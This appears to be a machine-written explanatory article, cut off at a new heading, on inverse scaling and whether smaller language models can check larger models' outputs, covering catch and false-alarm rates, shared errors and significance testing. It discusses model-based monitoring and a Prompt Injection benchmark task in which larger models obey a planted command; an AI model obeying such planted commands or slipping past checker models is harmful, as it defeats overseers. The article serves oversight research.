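# Using smaller models' strengths to check larger models: uneven competence across scale and mixed-model oversight

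## What a second model can add when competence is uneven

Larger language models are better than smaller ones on average, but on some tasks, and on some questions within most tasks, a smaller model gives the right answer and a larger one does not. Developers now rely on language models to check other models' output because there is too much for people to read. A mixed group of large and small models might catch errors that the largest of them would miss. The main reason to doubt this is that models learn from much the same text and often make the same mistakes.

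### Scale and the shapes of a scaling curve

*Scale* means the size of a model, which researchers measure in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, or in training compute, the arithmetic operations used in training. The two measures can rank models differently, since a small model may train on a lot of data. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) use training compute because it tracks performance better, but warn that compute can mislead when models come from different families. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) order models by total parameters and leave out closed models because they could not know their sizes. People who pair commercial models from two developers often have to guess which is larger.

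A scaling law is an equation for how a model's error at predicting text, its *loss*, shrinks as scale grows. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss follows L(N) = (K/N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters and K is a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by about 0.95, so a thousandfold increase reduces it by only about 40%. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives L = e + a/N^α + b/D^β as the basis of current practice, which adds the amount of training data D and a minimum loss e that no amount of scale removes. A lower loss at predicting text does not guarantee more right answers on a particular exam.

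As models get larger, their accuracy on a task can rise, fall (*inverse scaling*), or fall and then rise again (*U-shaped scaling*). While accuracy is falling, nobody can tell from the curve whether it will recover in larger models. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on eleven tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. The largest PaLM had 540 billion parameters and nearly five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Accuracy still got worse with scale on four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and simply improved on one. The recovery was often partial, with the largest model still scoring close to or below the smallest. Even so, a small model's lead over today's large model may disappear with the next release.

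Real curves are messier than this. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the rest, performance fell, went up and down, jumped suddenly, or was too noisy or had too little trend to classify. The shape can also depend on the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, one group's data gave an up-and-down curve and another's gave a clean one. The two groups had used different numbers of answer choices, among other details.

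A *reversal* is a task or set of questions on which a smaller model beats a larger one. Reversals occur widely, but in a small minority of comparisons. Saxena and colleagues tested 19 open models that take images as well as text, comparing every pair within a family on every subtask with at least 20 questions. The smaller model won by five questions or more in 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%). On most whole benchmarks, the largest model in each family was the best or close to it.

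Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, ran 31 models on 1,485 standard text-only benchmark problems and picked out 115 on which models with up to 10 billion parameters outscored those with 70 billion or more, 66.1% to 41.5%. This overstates the smaller models' advantage because Hakim used the same scores to choose the problems and to measure the gap. In a follow-up test with seven of the models, telling them to answer briefly removed two-thirds of the difference, so much of the larger models' weakness evidently came from the prompt.

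### Generator, checker, verdict

In the simplest form of oversight by models, one model, the *generator*, produces an output such as an answer, a summary or a piece of code. Another model, the *checker*, judges whether that output is right or acceptable. A human reviews the outputs the checker flags, and the rest are accepted. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes this as now a default tool. Developers use it to grade benchmarks, filter training text, supply reward signals during training and monitor systems in use.

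OpenAI runs one such arrangement on a large scale. Its coding system, Codex, writes changes to software, and an automated reviewer comments on the changes before anyone adopts them. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. It comments on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote entirely, and 46% of those comments lead the author to alter the code, compared with 53% of its comments on code that people wrote. An alteration is decent evidence, though not proof, that the comment was useful. Neither of the last two percentages measures how many bugs the reviewer missed.

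The Codex generator and its reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks. A different model can help when the first makes an error with full confidence. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) starts from this kind of error. In its example, Llama-3-8B, a model of 8 billion parameters, is asked what year the United States entered the Second World War. It confidently answers 1942 (the year was 1941), so its own uncertainty gives no warning. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, assigns "1942" a low probability.

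Experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, compared the generator's own uncertainty with a second model's surprise at the generator's answers. Each signal was scored by how often it ranked a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The generator's uncertainty scored 0.59 and the second model's surprise scored 0.73. These results show that a second model can help detect errors, but the checking model was either larger than the generator or about the same size, so it remains open whether a clearly smaller model can help in the same way.

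Two rates describe how good a checker is. The *catch rate* is the share of the generator's errors that it flags. The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that it flags. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. The checker flags 60 of the wrong ones and 90 of the 900 correct ones, so its catch rate is 60% and its false alarm rate is 10%. The human reviews 150 outputs instead of 1,000, and 60 of those 150, or 40%, are wrong. The checker misses the other 40 errors.

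Both rates matter, because a checker can reach a 100% catch rate by flagging everything. A checker whose two rates are equal is useless at any level, because it is no more likely to flag a wrong output than a right one. As the generator improves, a smaller share of the checker's flags are right. If only 20 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong, the same checker catches 12 of them and raises 98 false alarms, so 11% of its flags are right instead of 40%.

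Trębacz and colleagues calculate the expected value of a flag as the chance that it is right times the loss it prevents, minus the effort of having a human verify it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the damage of a false alarm. Suppose verifying a flag takes an hour and a false alarm wastes another hour through distraction and lost trust. When 40% of flags are right, checking them is worthwhile if a caught error saves more than 4 hours. When 11% are right, it has to save more than about 17 hours. OpenAI accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in return for fewer false alarms, reasoning that developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many.

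### Beating a larger model and catching its errors

A small model that outscores a larger one on a task may still be unable to check the larger model's answers, because it may not be able to do the task either. This is common among the known reversals. For example, McKenzie and colleagues describe a contest task made up of multiple-choice questions with a "not" inserted, such as what a beagle is not a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. Small models can't do this task and score near chance, but many larger ones score below chance, apparently because they pick up the link between beagle and dog and miss the negation.

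If a large model scores 30% on 100 yes/no questions and a small model scores 50% by guessing, their disagreements are worthless as error flags. The large model is wrong on 70 questions, and the small model disagrees with it on about 35 of those. The large model is right on the other 30, and the small model disagrees with it on about 15. The catch rate and the false alarm rate are therefore both about 50%. About 70% of the flags (35 of 50) mark real errors, which is the same as the large model's error rate across all 100 questions.

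Inverting every answer of the large model, on the other hand, would give a score of 70%. Its answers carry information, systematically upside down, while those of the small model carry none. (Inversion has narrow uses. It needs two-option questions, and somebody must already have found out, from questions with known answers, that the large model falls below chance on this kind. But with that knowledge in hand the small model has nothing to add.)

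An overseer wants a checker that is right where the generator is wrong and doesn't raise too many false alarms. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this. Suppose the large model gets 80 of another 100 yes/no questions right and the small model gets 60, and we again treat disagreement as a flag. How useful the flags are depends on which 60 questions the small model gets right.

| Where the small model is right | Errors caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 80 | Share of flags that are right |
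|---|---|---|---|
| Only where the large model is right too | 0 | 20 | 0% |
| Spread evenly over all questions | 12 | 32 | 27% |
| On all 20 of the large model's errors, and 40 others | 20 | 40 | 33% |

At the same 60% accuracy, the catch rate ranges from 0% to 100%. In the middle row, the two models err independently. For yes/no questions, this gives a small model with accuracy *a* a catch rate of *a* and a false alarm rate of 1 − *a*. The difference, 2*a* − 1, is zero for a guesser. The bottom row shows the extreme of *complementary competence*, where one model is right on the questions another gets wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using two models that each score 50% and may fail on entirely different questions.

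Some real reversals look useful by this standard. On a set of 150 visual jigsaw questions, Saxena and colleagues found that a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 84%, while a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 62%. Only the small model was right on 44 questions, and only the large one was right on 11. If every disagreement with the small model had been flagged as a possible error, the flags would have caught at least 44 of the large model's 57 errors (about 77%) and wrongly flagged 11 of its 93 correct answers (about 12%). This was one of the most lopsided of more than 10,000 comparisons, so the small model's advantage would probably be smaller on new questions. Answering a question well is also a different skill from judging another model's answer to it.

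A second judge can be worth consulting even if it is less accurate overall. The clearest measurement of this comes from people working alongside an AI rater. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had both rate the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models. The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time and the majority vote of the human raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, the humans were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human verdict on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is small because the humans' advantage amounts to about 30 sentences, and it may be slightly overstated because the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences.

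Other attempts gained less. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong and the humans were right on 8.9% of items, so no method of choosing between them could gain more than that. The actual gain was 0.4 percentage points. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and found considerable room for improvement, but the combining methods they tried were, on average, little better than the better single source. It seems much easier to show that a weaker judge is sometimes right than to identify the cases in which it is.

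Mixed groups of models face the same difficulty, and their members can also share mistakes. When a checker accepts the generator's error, nobody finds out. For this reason, *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) treats agreement between models as weak evidence that an output is correct, and disagreement as strong evidence that somebody should look at it. Its own testbed had accepted a faulty translation, which was discovered only because a different model, tried out to save money, disagreed on that one item. How often a second model exposes an error this way depends on error correlation, which is how much more often two models fail on the same items than their separate error rates would predict. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

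The first step in using a smaller model as a checker is therefore to find a reversal and confirm on new questions that the small model is competent there and not just guessing. The next is to test whether it can also judge the larger model's outputs, and to measure how many errors the two models share. Both steps should come before choosing the members of a *mixed panel* (several checkers that differ in size, developer or training) and deciding how to combine their verdicts. The last step is to test the whole panel on errors whose location is already known before relying on it.

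## Tasks on which smaller models did better, and why

Most of the known cases where smaller models did better come from questions that people wrote to trip up larger models. An early and well-known set is TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), whose questions some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. For example, the true answer to a question about how to treat a viral infection is rest and fluids, and one of the false answers is a full course of antibiotics. *Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) describes two multiple-choice versions. In one, a single option is true, and the model has to give it a higher probability than any other. In the other, several options can be true, and their total probability has to exceed that of the false ones.

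Lin and colleagues found that larger models were less likely to correctly answer questions that some people get wrong because of common misconceptions. This is probably because a model trained to predict what people write learns their misconceptions along with their knowledge, and a larger model learns both better. McKenzie and colleagues note that a later method, training on human ratings, reversed the trend.

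### The Inverse Scaling Prize

McKenzie and colleagues ran the Inverse Scaling Prize in 2022 to find more such tasks. Over two rounds, people submitted 99 tasks. Each had to include at least 300 questions and a plot of how OpenAI's GPT-3 models of different sizes did on them. The organisers then ran the tasks on other series of models, including unreleased ones from Anthropic and DeepMind that entrants could not have tuned their questions to. The training compute of these models ranged from about 10^18 to 10^23 operations.

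A set of true/false questions with the answers swapped would also show inverse scaling, since better models would disagree with the labels more often. To rule this out, contractors answered a sample of at least 50 questions from each winning task and agreed with the entrants' labels on 98% to 100% of them.

The organisers gave eleven third prizes of $5,000. They gave no second prize and no $100,000 grand prize, mainly because no entrant had shown convincingly that the failure would matter in real use. The contest established that smaller models from several developers can do better than larger ones on some tasks. It provides little evidence of how common such tasks are, because the entrants were looking for them.

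On ten of the eleven tasks, the organisers scored a model by which of the listed answers it gave the highest probability. The model could not write out any reasoning first, which turned out to be important.

### Four proposed causes

In four of the winning tasks, the prompt conflicts with what the model has memorised. McKenzie and colleagues call this cause a *strong prior*. In Resisting Correction, the model has to repeat sentences exactly, including any mistakes. One sentence, about larger models, includes the phrase "will follow prios over directions", and the model has to choose between "prios" and "priors" as the next word. Small models usually copy the typo, while larger ones correct it more often, apparently because they predict the usual wording more strongly. Fine-tuning the models to follow instructions made this worse in two series, which is surprising because the task is to follow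 a simple instruction.

The same conflict appears in code. McKenzie and colleagues cite an experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, who swapped two of Python's built-in functions and found that larger models completed the resulting programs less accurately than smaller ones. More reversals may therefore be found where the right output looks like a mistake, such as in verbatim transcripts or contracts that give a common word an unusual meaning.

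Prompt Injection, another of the strong-prior tasks, requires the model to repeat each sentence it receives and ignore any command inside it, such as one to list the Seven Dwarves. Performance followed a different curve, improving up to roughly 10^21 operations of training compute and then getting worse. The smallest models could not repeat the sentences, somewhat larger ones could, and the largest began to obey the planted command. Checkers also read text written by others, so a checker too weak to follow a planted command might be safer from it, though the contest did not test models as checkers.

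Another cause is *unwanted imitation*, where a model copies bad patterns in its training text. TruthfulQA is one example. Another is Modus Tollens, named after a rule of logic that people often misapply. The model reads that if John has a pet then John has a dog, and that John doesn't have a dog. It then has to say whether it follows that John doesn't have a pet, which it does. In most series, the small models scored near 100% and the large ones near 0%.

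Those extreme scores arise at least partly because the correct answer to every question in the set is "Yes", so any model that always answers "Yes" gets full marks. The decline in larger models is real, but the small models' high scores are not evidence that they can reason.

Imitation can also hurt a large model's performance without making it worse than a smaller model. McKenzie and colleagues cite a study by Chen and colleagues of Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. When the prompt contained subtle bugs, larger versions still wrote more correct code than smaller ones, but the gap between their results on buggy and clean prompts grew with size.

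A *distractor task* is an easier task that resembles the one the prompt requires, and the model does it instead. In NeQA, the set of questions with an inserted "not", the distractor task is answering the question without the "not". In a Sig Figs example, the model has to express 93786.33378597 to two significant digits, and the options are 94000 and 93786.33, which is the number rounded to two decimal places. Small models guess, while many larger ones have learned to round but consistently choose the decimal version.

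The last proposed cause is a set of *misleading examples* in the prompt. Hindsight Neglect begins with ten solved questions about whether somebody was right to take a bet. All ten answers are correct, but every good bet happened to win and every bad bet happened to lose. In the final question, a bad bet wins. David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5, plays, and earns $5. The bet's expected value is 0.94 × (−50) + 0.06 × 5, or −$46.70, so he was wrong to play. Models large enough to notice the pattern tended to say that he was right because he won, while smaller ones answered more or less at random.

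The organisers proposed these categories of cause as hypotheses after seeing the results, and the boundaries between them are loose. Wei and colleagues could describe all eleven tasks as containing a distractor (in Resisting Correction, writing the most likely sentence). Michaelov and Bergen found that the categories do not separate the tasks on which models get worse during training from those on which they don't. The categories are more useful for suggesting where to search than for making predictions.

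### What changed with larger models and better prompts

Wei and colleagues found that only four of the eleven tasks still showed inverse scaling on Google's PaLM models. For oversight, the comparison between the smallest and largest PaLM matters more than the shape of the curve. The table gives both models' accuracy, in percent, on the ten tasks scored by accuracy. The last two columns give their accuracy with one solved example added to the prompt.

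| Task | 1 billion parameters | 540 billion | 1 billion, with example | 540 billion, with example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 82.7 | 95.2 | 98.4 |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 40.2 | 55.9 | 57.8 |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 44.1 | 64.8 | 69.1 |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 76.0 | 100.0 | 50.5 |
| NeQA | 43.7 | 40.0 | 51.7 | 52.7 |
| Sig Figs | 40.8 | 59.9 | 41.2 | 74.2 |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4 | 36.7 | 49.3 | 47.9 |
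| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 24.4 |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 88.3 | 53.0 | 84.1 |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0 | 90.6 | 8.1 | 89.6 |

With the original prompts, the smallest model beat the largest on seven of the ten tasks. With one example in the prompt, it did so on two, Modus Tollens and Into the Unknown, and both models scored close to chance on Into the Unknown. Of the four tasks that had stayed inverse, three became U-shaped and Redefine became roughly flat.

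The choice of example mattered, though. In the runs in the table, each question came with a different, randomly chosen example. In Pattern Match Suppression, the model has to break a repeating sequence of symbols. When Wei and colleagues used the same example for every question in that task, the largest model's score fell from 24.4% to 0.2%, and the task showed inverse scaling again.

Letting the models reason step by step helped the large ones most. With a worked example that included the reasoning, the largest PaLM reached 89.0% on NeQA and 83.4% on Into the Unknown, while the smallest stayed near 50% on both. On Sig Figs, however, the largest model did much worse with reasoning than without. Today's leading models routinely reason before answering, so a smaller model's lead in a test without reasoning is weak evidence that it would lead in use.

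GPT-4, released in 2023, continued the recovery. It was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra, and it scored 100% on Hindsight Neglect, where accuracy had fallen across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5. The clear exception was Memo Trap, where a model has to end a well-known saying with a different word, as in "Absence makes the heart grow heavy". GPT-4 scored below chance on this task and below every GPT-3 model.

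By 2025, most of these failures had largely disappeared. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) ran nine of the Prize tasks on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini and o3. All three models stayed above 98% on Modus Tollens, and accuracy on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra was mostly near perfect. The researchers varied how long the models reasoned, not their size, so they did not test whether any small model of that year still did better. But a checker has almost no errors to catch on tasks that a large model nearly always gets right.

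### Small models that were only guessing

Wei and colleagues suggest that the curves are U-shaped because models pass through three stages as they get larger. A small model can do neither the real task nor the distractor task, so it guesses. A medium-sized model can do the distractor task, and its accuracy falls below chance. A large model can ignore the distractor and do the real task. The Hindsight Neglect results fit this explanation well, with accuracy of 46.7%, 20.0%, 44.8% and 88.3% as PaLM gets larger. The researchers call the explanation speculative and did not test it directly.

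If they are right, many of the Prize reversals are useless for oversight, because flags from a model that is guessing carry no information. In the table, the smallest PaLM scored within about seven points of 50% on Memo Trap, NeQA, Into the Unknown and Hindsight Neglect. Modus Tollens also has to be excluded, because of its "Yes" answers.

On the remaining two tasks, Resisting Correction and Redefine, the smallest model scored well above chance. The three-stage account doesn't fit them, since the small model could evidently do the real task or something close to it. Both are strong-prior tasks, so that category is the most promising of the four for finding checkers.

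Even so, neither task is a strong case for a mixed panel. A few lines of code can compare two strings and show which typos the model kept and which it corrected, so no second language model is needed. On Redefine, the largest model overtook the smallest once it had an example to follow, so an overseer would do better to improve the prompt. A small checker is worth having when its advantage remains after such simple fixes, which isn't clearly true for any of the Prize tasks.

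### Reversals during training and during reasoning

A model can also get worse at a task as it trains. Michaelov and Bergen tested eight open Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on ten Prize tasks and both versions of TruthfulQA. They used copies of each model saved at eight points in training, from 4 billion to 300 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). Accuracy clearly fell during training on five of the twelve tasks: the two TruthfulQA versions, Hindsight Neglect, Memo Trap and Pattern Match Suppression. Larger models generally declined faster on these five. The largest one or two models also showed signs of decline on three other tasks.

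On Resisting Correction, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia was among the best models until fairly late in training, but its performance then dropped. McKenzie and colleagues saw something similar in Anthropic's largest test model, whose accuracy on that task rose and fell more than once. An earlier copy of a model can therefore be better at some things than the finished one, which would give developers a cheap candidate for a checker, though neither group tried this. Michaelov and Bergen advise retesting a model after every update, and this applies to checkers as much as to generators.

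More reasoning can also lower accuracy. Gema and colleagues gave models trivial counting problems padded with irrelevant material. A prompt might mention an apple and an orange, add one or more statements about probabilities, and end with the question of how many fruits there are. The answer was always 2. They varied the length of the reasoning by telling the model how much to write and, separately, by sampling five answers to each question and ranking them from shortest to longest.

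Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as it reasoned for longer. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model, answered correctly about 70% of the time in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 barely changed. In a separate test, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Showing it some other students' grades largely fixed this.

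The evidence that longer reasoning causes the errors is weaker where the models chose the length themselves, because a model may write more when it is already struggling with the problem. On logic puzzles, all nine models were less accurate in their longer answers when they chose the length. But when the researchers set the length, four of them improved with more reasoning and the other five showed no clear trend. The counting result for Claude Opus 4 is more convincing because it appeared both when the model chose the length and when the researchers set it.

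This suggests that a model that answers quickly, whatever its size, might provide a useful second opinion for oversight, though probably only on certain kinds of question. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on four standard sets of arithmetic problems, including one with simple distractions added.

### False statements and stray words

Size can also help and hurt on what looks like the same skill. A language model becomes more likely to produce a word merely because the word has appeared in its prompt, an effect known as *contextual entrainment*. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured it with questions such as the capital of Germany. They put a short text before the question and recorded the change in the model's *logit* for a wrong word, which is the raw score from which it calculates the word's probability:

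Δ = logit with the text − logit without it

The text could be a false statement, such as that the capital of Germany is Munich, or a stray word, such as "Calculator". From the smallest Cerebras-GPT model (111 million parameters) to the largest (13 billion), the pull of a false statement fell from 9.69 to 2.30, while the pull of a stray word rose from 0.82 to 1.97.

Both trends roughly follow a power law, E(N) = a·N^b, where E is the pull and N is the number of parameters. The exponent b is −0.33 for false statements and +0.22 for stray words, so doubling the number of parameters cuts the pull of a false statement by about 20% and raises that of a stray word by about 16%. True statements on a related subject followed the same trend as false ones, though less strongly, and irrelevant sentences followed the same trend as stray words. The Pythia models showed the same split.

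These numbers are changes in scores, not counts of wrong answers. In the largest model, a stray "Calculator" multiplies the odds of that word against the right answer by about 9, compared with about 2 in the smallest. But "Calculator" is initially so unlikely as the name of a capital city that a model will presumably still output "Berlin".

A small model might then cope better with a prompt full of irrelevant text. But checking usually means reading a claim that may be false and deciding whether to believe it, and small models were the worst at resisting false claims. A false statement influenced even the largest model slightly more than a stray word did. So although entrainment by stray words does get worse with size, entrainment on balance counts against using small models as checkers. Whether this holds beyond 13 billion parameters is unknown.

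### Easy questions that leading models still miss

Leading models of late 2026 still get some very easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 of them, in 136 groups of four close variants. One involves counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The first question in each group qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts and at least three out of four people solved it. Each of 18 newer models then answered every question six times.

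OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, answering 97.8% of questions correctly. The smallest models did far worse, with GPT-6 Luna at 74.8% and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at 68.7%. About three-quarters of all wrong answers came from misreading an image, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. Visual perception is also one of the areas where Saxena and colleagues found smaller models ahead of larger ones on ordinary benchmarks. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of the question and missed the changed detail, or accepted a false premise. These errors are much like those on Memo Trap, so strong priors still cause failures.

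Kelly and colleagues don't report how many of these questions a smaller model got right and a larger one missed, but their averages imply that there were some, at least between neighbouring models. Gemini 4 Neon, from Google's middle tier, was right 96.8% of the time, and the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon 95.6%. Over 544 questions, that difference means Neon did better on at least six. The margins of error overlap, so luck may account for some of the difference, and the tier is only a rough guide to a model's size.

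Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 also finished slightly ahead of the larger-tier Claude Opus 5.5, but only because Opus refused to answer more often (1.6% of the time, against 0.3% for Sonnet). Opus gave slightly fewer wrong answers (7.1% against 7.4%). Sonnet's lead is therefore no use to an overseer, who can notice a refusal without a checker.

The models also seem to fail on the same questions. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while very few failed on the other three. In groups where at least three models failed, the hardest question accounted for 61% of the failures on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on random questions in the group.

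False alarms would be a bigger problem with the smallest models as checkers. Suppose Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite checks GPT-6.2 Astra by answering the same 544 questions, and every disagreement counts as a flag. Astra gets about 12 questions wrong and Flash-Lite about 170. Even if the flags caught all 12 errors, there would also be roughly 160 or more false alarms, so only about 7% of the flags would be right. Many of the small models' mistakes are simple slips. Kelly and colleagues attribute 132 failures to getting an easy text procedure wrong, 111 of them by the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the response works out the correct result and then gives a different one.

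When a checker is closer in ability to the generator, its flags are much more likely to be correct. Carbon gets about 24 questions wrong and Neon about 17. If they never erred on the same question, flagging every disagreement would catch all 24 of Carbon's errors and raise 17 false alarms, so nearly 60% of the flags would be correct. The actual result would depend on how many of the 24 Neon also gets wrong with the same answer.

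## Checking that a smaller model's advantage is real

A smaller model can outscore a larger one by luck, because of a badly chosen prompt, or because somebody searched thousands of comparisons for that result. An overseer should rule out these explanations before using the smaller model as a checker.

### Comparing answers question by question

For each pair of models, Saxena and colleagues counted the questions that only the smaller model got right and subtracted the number that only the larger one got right. The result is the smaller model's *net advantage*. Their 375 reversals are the cases where the net advantage was at least 5 on a subtask (a category within a benchmark, such as organic chemistry).

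The models came from four families and had between about 1 billion and 241 billion parameters. Each answered 29,386 questions, mostly with an instruction to give only the answer. In 5,000 of the 10,434 comparisons, the larger model won by at least 5. Thirteen subtasks produced reversals, where the smaller model did better, in at least three of the four families, so those are less likely to be quirks of one developer's models. Reversals were rarer when the models differed greatly in size. In the three families with more than two sizes, the smallest model beat the largest in only 9 of 666 comparisons, so a very small checker would seldom have had an advantage.

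The largest net advantage was on Jigsaw, where a model must identify which of two images is the missing piece of a picture. The smaller Qwen model had 4 billion parameters (4B), and the larger had 30 billion (30B-A3B).

| | 30B-A3B right | 30B-A3B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B right | 81 | 45 | 126 |
| 4B wrong | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| Total | 90 | 60 | 150 |

At least one model was right on 135 questions (90%), compared with 84% for the small model alone. Because each question has two options, the models disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. Flagging every disagreement would catch 45 of the larger model's 60 errors (75%) and wrongly flag 9 of its 90 correct answers (10%).

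### McNemar's test

McNemar's test measures how easily chance could produce a split like 45 to 9. It ignores the 96 questions that both models got right or both got wrong, since these don't show which model is better. If the models were equally good, each of the other 54 questions would be like a coin toss. The chance of at least 45 heads in 54 tosses, called the *p-value*, is about 1 in 2.7 million.

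This is the exact version of the test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses in its two-sided form to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama. A common approximation, given in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

where b and c are the two counts. For Jigsaw this is 35²/54, or 22.7. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level.

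The net advantage alone can mislead. On questions about the mechanics of materials, Gemma 3's 4B model beat the 12B one on 73 questions and lost on 68. On questions about photosynthesis, a 14B InternVL model beat a 30B one on 5 questions and lost on none. The net advantage is 5 in both cases, but the p-value is about 0.37 for the first and 0.03 for the second.

Small sets of questions rarely show whether a smaller model's advantage is real. On 20 questions about detecting AI-generated content, Qwen's 2B model outscored the 4B one by 30 percentage points. But only the 2B model was right on 9 questions and only the 4B model on 3, and if the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to the 2B model about 7% of the time. Even a few hundred questions may be too few. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) ranks 13 models on 413 questions, and only two of the twelve pairs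 of adjacent models differ significantly.

A rough formula for the number of questions needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage is

n ≈ 7.85 × d / δ²

where d is the share of questions that only one model gets right and δ is the net advantage as a share of all questions. An advantage as large as the one on Jigsaw needs about 50 questions. If d is 20% and the advantage is 5 points, it takes about 630.

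Running each model several times also helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two kinds of noise. One arises because a model answers the same question differently each time, and the other arises from which questions happen to be in the test. Averaging over runs reduces only the first. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models' overall scores have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over runs lowers it to 2–4. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends both techniques.

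A small model's advantage can be statistically significant and still be useless for oversight, because the small model may do no better than guessing. In one of the ten strongest reversals, the models had to pick the real photograph out of four images. A 2B InternVL model beat a 30B one on 30 questions and lost on none. But in a repeat run, the small model scored 23.5% and the large one 2.3%, while guessing would give 25%. In another of the ten, the models had to say whether a camera was moving left or right, and Qwen's 8B model scored 51.9% against 24.1% for the 32B. About half of the ten are like this, with the small model near chance and the large one far below it. So an overseer also has to check that the small model does clearly better than guessing, as it does on Jigsaw.

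### Choosing the winners after the fact

Of the 375 reversals, 133 had a p-value below 0.05, but luck alone could produce that many. If the models in all 10,434 comparisons were equally good, up to about 520 comparisons would pass that test.

The usual remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter threshold so that only about 5% of the accepted findings should be false. When Saxena and colleagues applied it to the 375 reversals, 54 remained significant. But they had picked those 375 because they looked like reversals. When they corrected for all 10,434 comparisons, only 16 reversals remained significant, compared with 2,478 comparisons in which the larger model was significantly better. The second correction is the right one for anyone who has searched a whole benchmark for reversals. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, also corrects for every comparison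 run, including those a user might not report. Many of the other 359 reversals may be real but too small to detect.

Selection also exaggerates an advantage. A subtask usually reaches the top of a list partly through a real difference and partly through good luck. The luck won't repeat on new questions, so the measured advantage tends to shrink, an effect called *regression to the mean*.

One example comes from Saxena and colleagues, who tested models on both a small and a large set of questions from the MMMU benchmark. On the small set's 29 questions about the mechanics of materials, InternVL's 38B model beat the 241B one on 10 and lost on none. Five other pairs of InternVL models also showed reversals on these questions, but none of the six pairs did on the large set's 364 questions about the same subject.

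Repeating the same questions is a weaker check because it doesn't test whether the advantage extends to other questions. The researchers reran six of their ten strongest cases on different hardware. The net advantage on Jigsaw fell from 36 to 25, but two others rose to 37, and the total for the six was 189 both times. This suggests that run-to-run variation had not inflated these cases overall.

Luck is an even bigger problem when the aim is to find individual questions on which a small model does better. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early Google language model, in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* Two copies of the same size, fine-tuned from different random starting points, disagreed on about 8% of questions, although their overall accuracy differed by only 0.1 points. Most of the questions that only the small model gets right in a single comparison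 may therefore be due to luck.

To measure the noise, the researchers trained 50 copies of each of five sizes of BERT. They then formed two groups, each containing half of the small copies and half of the large ones, so that any difference between the groups had to be due to chance. After allowing for chance, the largest BERT was still worse than the smallest on at least 1–4% of questions, depending on the task. Some of those questions had wrong or debatable labels. The researchers read the rest and could see no pattern. Without a pattern, even real reversals are hard to use, since an overseer wouldn't know when to consult the small model.

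### Prompts, answer order and cut-off answers

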